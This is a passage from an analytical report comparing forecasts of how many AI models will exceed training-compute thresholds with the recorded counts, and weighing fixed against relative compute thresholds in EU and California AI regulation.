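Kumar and Manning also tested their method on past years by comparing its results with the number of models that had passed each threshold by the end of 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Every observed count fell within the 90% interval, although some were at its edge.

This test is weak support for the forecast because the size bands follow the pattern of 2017 to 2023, which includes the years the method was supposed to predict. The test shows that the method can reproduce the data it was based on. A stricter test would set every parameter from data up to 2019 and then predict the following years, as Epoch AI did with a simplified version of its own method.

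Wide intervals also make the test easier to pass. If an interval ran from 10 to 30 models, any count in that range would pass, although a regulator would plan very differently for 10 models than for 30. Results at the edge of an interval deserve attention because a slightly narrower interval would have missed them.

The four years also provide only twelve counts for the thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and four of these are zero. The counts are cumulative, so a model released in 2021 appears again in 2022 and 2023, and one good or bad prediction can affect several results. Even if the counts were independent and the intervals had exactly the right width, there would be a 28% chance of all twelve falling inside them.

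The retrodiction also provides little evidence about the thresholds that matter now, because it covered only one year in which any models crossed 10^25 FLOP and no year in which any crossed 10^26.

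## How the projections compare with each other and with the record

Epoch AI's counts are for the start of a year and Kumar and Manning's are for the end, so Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2027 is comparable with Kumar and Manning's for the end of 2026. The table shows median cumulative counts of models above 10^26 FLOP on matching dates.

| End of year | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning | Ratio |
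|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | about 30 | 24 | 1.3 |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 137 to 157 | 81 | 1.7 to 1.9 |

The last Epoch AI figure is an interpolation between 80 and Epoch AI's projection of 235 for the start of 2030. Because the projected growth accelerates but is slower than exponential, the figure should lie between the geometric and arithmetic means of 80 and 235. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the same date is 45 to 148, so Epoch AI's median would be near or above the top of it. Kumar and Manning's median is closer to Epoch AI's conservative scenario, which reaches 61 models one year after that date.

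### Where the gap comes from

Differences in the projected size of the largest run explain roughly half of the gap. If Epoch AI's starting point of 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP grows 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold a year, the largest run reaches 2 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The simplified version of Kumar and Manning's method gives 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP for that year. It starts from a smaller run and reduces the training share in 2027.

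The simplified formula gives 25 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, while Epoch AI projects 50. With Epoch AI's larger run, the formula gives 35 to 42, so the larger run accounts for 10 to 17 of the 25-model difference.

The rest of the difference comes from how each method distributes models below the largest training run. The simplified formula puts about 15 models a year in each factor of ten of compute below that run. Epoch AI's assumptions imply about eight models near the largest run in 2027 and another 42 between those and 10^26 FLOP, because most of its notable models are far below the largest run.

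These differences partly cancel in 2025. Epoch AI's largest run is bigger, but it has few models near the frontier, which keeps its count low while the threshold is still close to the frontier. As the frontier moves further above 10^26 FLOP, models further below it also pass the threshold, and the two projections diverge.

Both projections take the spread of model sizes from Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, so the closeness of their early figures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projections would be. Epoch AI also thanks Romeo Dean for comments on a draft, and Kumar and Manning took their lower growth rate from his compute forecast. If the dataset misses large models because their developers keep training compute secret, both projections will have the same error, and so will any test of them against the known counts, which also come from Epoch AI.

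### The score at the end of 2025

| Threshold | Known count | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | Kumar and Manning, median | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 36 | 32 to 64 | 45 | – |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 or 3 | 3 to 11 | 7 | 10 |

The known count above 10^25 FLOP is inside Kumar and Manning's interval, although it would fall just below, at 31, if the doubtful entries share base models. Kumar and Manning had already counted about 30 models in April 2025, so two more by December were enough to reach the lower end. Reaching their median required 15 more than the April count, and outsiders have identified about six.

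Undisclosed models probably explain only part of that difference. Epoch AI's August 2026 table includes eight full-size closed models from the last five months of 2025 without a compute estimate: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google. Several are probably later versions of the same base model, so they are unlikely to add the nine models above the threshold needed to reach 45. The true count seems more likely to be around 40.

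The record above 10^26 FLOP is further from the projections. The three known models are Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, which may share a base with Grok-3. That count is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and is less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. If the known count is right, Epoch AI's projection was 7 models too high after seven months, compared with an average error of 5 in its two-year test on past data.

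The two projections seem to have been wrong for different reasons. Epoch AI's growth rates imply that the largest training run would reach about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the start of 2026, but the largest known run is still Grok 4, at a quarter of that. Epoch AI's assumption about how many models would be close to the largest run in compute was much more accurate. It implies six or seven such models for 2025. Six known models from that year used more than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, and a seventh, Claude Sonnet 4, used exactly a tenth.

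Kumar and Manning's projections show the opposite pattern. The simplified version of their method projects a largest run of 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which Grok 4 exceeded. But they project 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice as many as are publicly known.

The gap between the projections and the known count of models above 10^26 FLOP will look much larger by the end of 2026, unless the known count starts to rise again. The median projections for that date are 24 and 30 models, and even in Epoch AI's conservative scenario the number is about 10. But nearly all the candidate models from 2026 lack a compute estimate, so the known count for that year is a poor test of any forecast.

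### Human forecasts

In July 2024, Epoch AI asked its staff how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Their 90th percentile estimates averaged 25, which means they saw only about a 10% chance of a higher number. A known count of three is compatible with that, but the 90th percentile alone doesn't show what number the staff thought most likely. It is too early to check the staff's March 2025 forecasts, which were for 2027 and 2028.

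Forecasting websites have mostly asked whether any model will pass a given threshold and how large the largest training run will be. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a 90% chance that the US government would judge a model to have passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, probably because he revoked the order that required developers to report such models. Outside estimates for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 suggest that models did pass 10^26 FLOP in time, but the forecast cannot count as a success because the question depended on a government finding.

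Another Metaculus question asks how much more training compute the largest model from a non-authoritarian country will have used than the largest from an authoritarian one at the start of 2030. The 24 forecasters put the difference at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 5.4 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^26. Grok 4 is already about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP ahead of the highest estimate for a Chinese model. The gap could still narrow by 2030, but so far these forecasters have underestimated either the size of American runs or how far Chinese ones would trail. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) stopped taking forecasts in March 2025 and is due to resolve at the end of 2030.

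The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a run of 10^27 FLOP is open until June 2027. The organisers will resolve it using the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence label. If a developer releases a model without compute information, the organisers will wait for Epoch AI's estimate, so the question could remain unresolved for some time after a large run.

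Neither Epoch AI nor Kumar and Manning seem to have revised their projections in 2026. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in a Transformer article published after GPT-5 came out that a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP was unlikely before 2027. That is the nearest thing to a revision, since Epoch AI's median projection puts the first models above that threshold in early 2026, about a year after Grok-3.

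Epoch AI's newer figures for the inputs, however, would probably raise the projected counts. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023 and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The projection used 1.3 for price-performance and about 3 for investment. In its later report on 2030, Epoch AI also expects the largest models of that year to use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of writing. If the baseline is Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP, well within the range of the original projection.

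### Why the known count is so low

The choice of what counts as a separate model explains little of the shortfall above 10^26 FLOP, because Grok 4 is the only doubtful case among the three known models. Counting every later version separately would raise the recorded total, but that total would no longer measure what the projections predicted.

Undisclosed runs could explain much more. The record would match Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2025 if four models had been trained above 10^26 FLOP without outsiders knowing. Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are plausible candidates, and Google has far more chips than xAI had when it trained Grok-3. Matching Epoch AI's figure of 10 would require seven such models, which would mean that most of the leading closed models of 2025 came from separate runs above 10^26 FLOP. This is hard to believe, because GPT-5 probably did not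 come from such a run.

There is direct evidence that single training runs grew less than Epoch AI assumed, at least in 2025. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, partly because of limited hardware. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. Using that many for months would have left too few for experiments and for serving users. In You's view, it is also unrealistic to release a model with 100 times as much compute every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. A three-year cycle, which would require roughly fivefold annual growth, might be feasible. Some people suggest that xAI has already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer calls this dubious.

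The hardware limit had eased by the end of 2025, when 200,000 H100s would have been about 11% of OpenAI's estimated compute, and it has eased further since. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^27 operations in about 20 days. If the largest training run of 2026 was no bigger than Grok 4's, it was because developers chose not to use more compute.

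They may have had good reasons, because experiments and users compete for the same chips and leave only a small share for final training runs. Denain and Wu also point out that a company behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders, or train on their models' outputs, and reach similar results at a fraction of the cost. Fewer companies would then have reason to train near the top, which fits the record better than Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16.

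But a low share for final runs does not by itself explain a count of three. The five American developers with published estimates had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. If they used 5% of that for final runs at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in a year. That would be enough to train all 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in Kumar and Manning's median projection for 2026, at an average of 2.2 × 10^26 each. Later training that goes into a model still counts towards its total, so the shift to later training lowers the count only when developers keep improving an old base model or when the whole run ends up smaller.

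Slower growth in the largest runs is probably the main reason Epoch AI's figure for 2025 was too high, with undisclosed runs making up some of the difference. Undisclosed runs matter more for 2026.

Better data on the closed flagship models of late 2025 and 2026 would separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed runs | Many flagships above 10^26 FLOP, some of them above 10^27 |
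| Counting unit | Many releases above 10^26 FLOP that share a few pre-training runs |
| Slower growth in single runs | Flagships mostly at or below Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute used for other purposes | Company accounts in which final runs take a shrinking share of compute |

The EU notifications should contain the compute figures. The accounts may become available if OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public, in which case Denain and Wu hope to repeat their analysis.

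Even if hidden runs have kept the true count close to the projections so far, growth could slow later. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and that on current trends frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. That may become harder once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. Both limits would most affect the later years of the projections, when Epoch AI expects more than 150 new models above 10^26 FLOP in two years.

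## What rising counts mean for fixed and relative thresholds

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 was the only known model above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 such models by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projects 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If both thresholds stay where they are, the rules will cover many more models each year without lawmakers having decided to expand coverage.

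Whether rising counts are a problem depends on what a threshold is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues ask whether regulators want to learn early about the most advanced models or to cover every model with a certain level of capability. Only a limited number of models can be among the most advanced at any time, but the number with a given level of capability keeps growing.

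### The case for a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold is predictable because a developer can compare its planned training compute with a published number, without knowing anything about its competitors. Erben and colleagues note that training usually takes two to six months and that companies then sell and integrate the model for much longer. If the threshold moved during that period, a company could face obligations it had not planned for.

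Another argument for fixed thresholds is about risk. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could help someone carry out a cyberattack in 2023, it can still do so in 2028, however large other models have become. Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from absolute compute or compute relative to the frontier. If risk depends on absolute compute, a rising count correctly shows that the number of risky models is growing.

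One reply is that a dangerous capability may become less dangerous as people build defences, some of them using newer AI models. But Erben and colleagues also describe the link between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood, which makes it hard to know when a threshold could safely be raised.

A regulator that wanted to cover a constant level of capability would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. This would bring in many older models, so Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

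### The case for raising it

Regulators have limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. If the rules covered all 36 models in the updated research count, the unit would have one employee per model. With 165 models, it would have one for every four or five. Providers must evaluate their own models, so the unit doesn't have to test every one, but someone still has to check the results.

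A fixed threshold also reaches smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, and the price will fall as hardware improves. By 2028, the largest run could be well over a thousand times the threshold, but a developer just above 10^25 FLOP would have the same basic duties as the leaders.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That threshold currently looks too high, because only three models are publicly known to exceed it, with Claude Opus 4 as a possible fourth. It would soon be too low if either projection is right, since both put more than 20 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026.

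GPT-5 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index when OpenAI released it, but it would probably also have fallen below the higher threshold, leaving the Commission to designate it separately.

### How relative thresholds work

A relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run, so it rises when that run gets larger. In an example from Kumar and Manning, who call such thresholds "frontier-connected", a regulator identifies the largest model that exists at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during those three months faces extra reporting requirements if it is at least a tenth as large.

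They forecast how many new models would meet three versions of this test each year. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Distance from the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within a factor of about 30 | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

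The median count under a relative threshold hardly changes from year to year, because the threshold rises with the largest training run. If the threshold is set at a tenth of that run's compute, the median is 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around a steady count than around one that keeps accelerating.

Individual years could still differ a lot. The intervals for a factor of ten run from 6 models to 35, mainly because nobody knows how many developers will keep up with the leader. Past counts also varied. Kumar and Manning's data have 7 new models within a factor of ten in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on those four years, all the counts fell inside the 90% intervals, but the median predictions were 12, 9, 9 and 9.

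These are also yearly figures. If models keep their obligations after the frontier advances, the total number of covered models still grows, by about 60 between 2025 and 2028 on the median forecast. That is less than half of the roughly 140 new models Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP over the same four years. A regulator would have to release older models from the rules to keep the total steady.

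### An example with known models

If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how this threshold would divide the 36 known models if the regulator applied it to all of them.

| Position | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Llama 4 Behemoth |
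| Exactly at the threshold | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| No compute estimate | 8 | o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Sora, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 |
| Below | 20 | Includes GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max |

All six models above the threshold date from 2025. Llama 4 Behemoth is only 4% above it, and GPT-5 would fall below it if its true compute were a quarter lower than estimated.

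The result depends heavily on the speculative estimate for Grok 4. If Grok 4 actually used only 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would be the largest known model, at 3.8 × 10^26, and the threshold would fall to 3.8 × 10^25. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 would be above it, and Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o would be almost exactly at it.

One unusually large run could have the opposite effect. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the relative threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and none of the 36 models would exceed it, although they would be just as capable as before.

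### The need to know the largest run

The main objection to a relative threshold is that applying it requires knowing the size of the largest training run, and the leading developers no longer publish this. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could not work out whether the rules would apply to it, because that would depend on how much compute a competitor had used but not disclosed.

Erben and colleagues point out that Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and supply the information on request, and that Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. The Commission could therefore collect the figures privately and publish only the resulting threshold. But if the threshold were a tenth of the largest run's compute, anyone could multiply it by ten to get the secret figure, unless the Commission rounded the threshold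 heavily.

The Commission would also have to trust what developers told it. It can compare an estimate of training compute based on hardware with one based on parameters and training data, but the two can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons would not expose deliberate fraud.

They also worry that linking the threshold directly to the largest run would make planning harder and could tempt leading companies to reveal or withhold information to move the threshold. For example, a company with one enormous model might announce its size to free its smaller models from the rules. A relative threshold could also miss models that reach the same capabilities with less compute.

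Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead tie the threshold to the general growth trend, which would make it less sensitive to a single run. But the trend may not match what developers do. If the 10^25 threshold had risen fourfold a year since EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, it would reach 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, higher than any publicly known training run.

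For these reasons, they tentatively prefer that a permanent expert body continuously assess the threshold. This body could consider algorithmic progress and the regulator's capacity as well as compute. However, developers would have less certainty because they could not calculate the next threshold in advance.

### Does compute identify the right models?

Fixed and relative thresholds are both based on the assumption that training compute is a good guide to which models deserve attention. The table compares compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

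| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
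| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

The scores for the first four models come from an Epoch AI table slightly newer than the August 2026 table used for the others. Where the two tables overlap, the scores of these models differ by at most half a point.

The near-tie between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 is weak evidence, because the compute estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong by more than the sevenfold gap between the two models. The comparison with the original GPT-4 is much stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores over 23 points higher with roughly half of GPT-4's compute. It also outscores every model on the list of 33 that has an index score.

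How developers use their compute can matter more than the amount. GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 11 points higher. DeepSeek gained 9 points between DeepSeek-V3 and the May 2025 version of R1 with only about a fifth more compute. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving existing base models with so little extra compute. They saw no sign of a general shift toward this approach, but their expert group finished its work in June 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

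This evidence points to a serious problem for a regulator that wants to cover all models above a certain capability. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP includes GPT-4 but, if only pre-training compute counts, leaves out the far more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A threshold that leaves out DeepSeek-V4-Pro does less damage if the aim is to find the most advanced models of the moment, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not a frontier model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 one day earlier, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 158.6, about 9 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek had roughly matched what OpenAI achieved eight months earlier. It is impossible to check whether compute still separates the leaders from the rest, because the models with the highest scores in 2026 have no public compute estimates.

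Supporters of compute thresholds treat compute as a first filter, not a precise measure of risk, and rely on closer evaluation to show which models are actually dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened but consider the alternatives worse. Benchmark scores, for example, are only available once there is a model to test.

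EU law can exempt a harmless model above the threshold through rebuttal and cover a dangerous one below it through designation. Designation is the weaker remedy because someone must first notice the dangerous model, which did not have to go through the extra evaluations. Designation also takes staff time, and staff have less time to look for missed models when the threshold covers hundreds of others.

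### Official reviews

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it because it makes training runs of a given size more common. The provision sets no date for a review.

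The JRC study is the most detailed official examination of the question so far. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists it among six reports on general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected the findings to inform policy under the AI Act, but the recommendation of 10^26 FLOP came from outside experts and is not the Commission's position.

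In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would matter more if the Commission relied less on compute. By April, experts and EU governments had called for an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months and described the decision as a test of whether the EU could adapt its rules while keeping them predictable.

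According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which includes the 10^26 threshold. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would still take new legislation.
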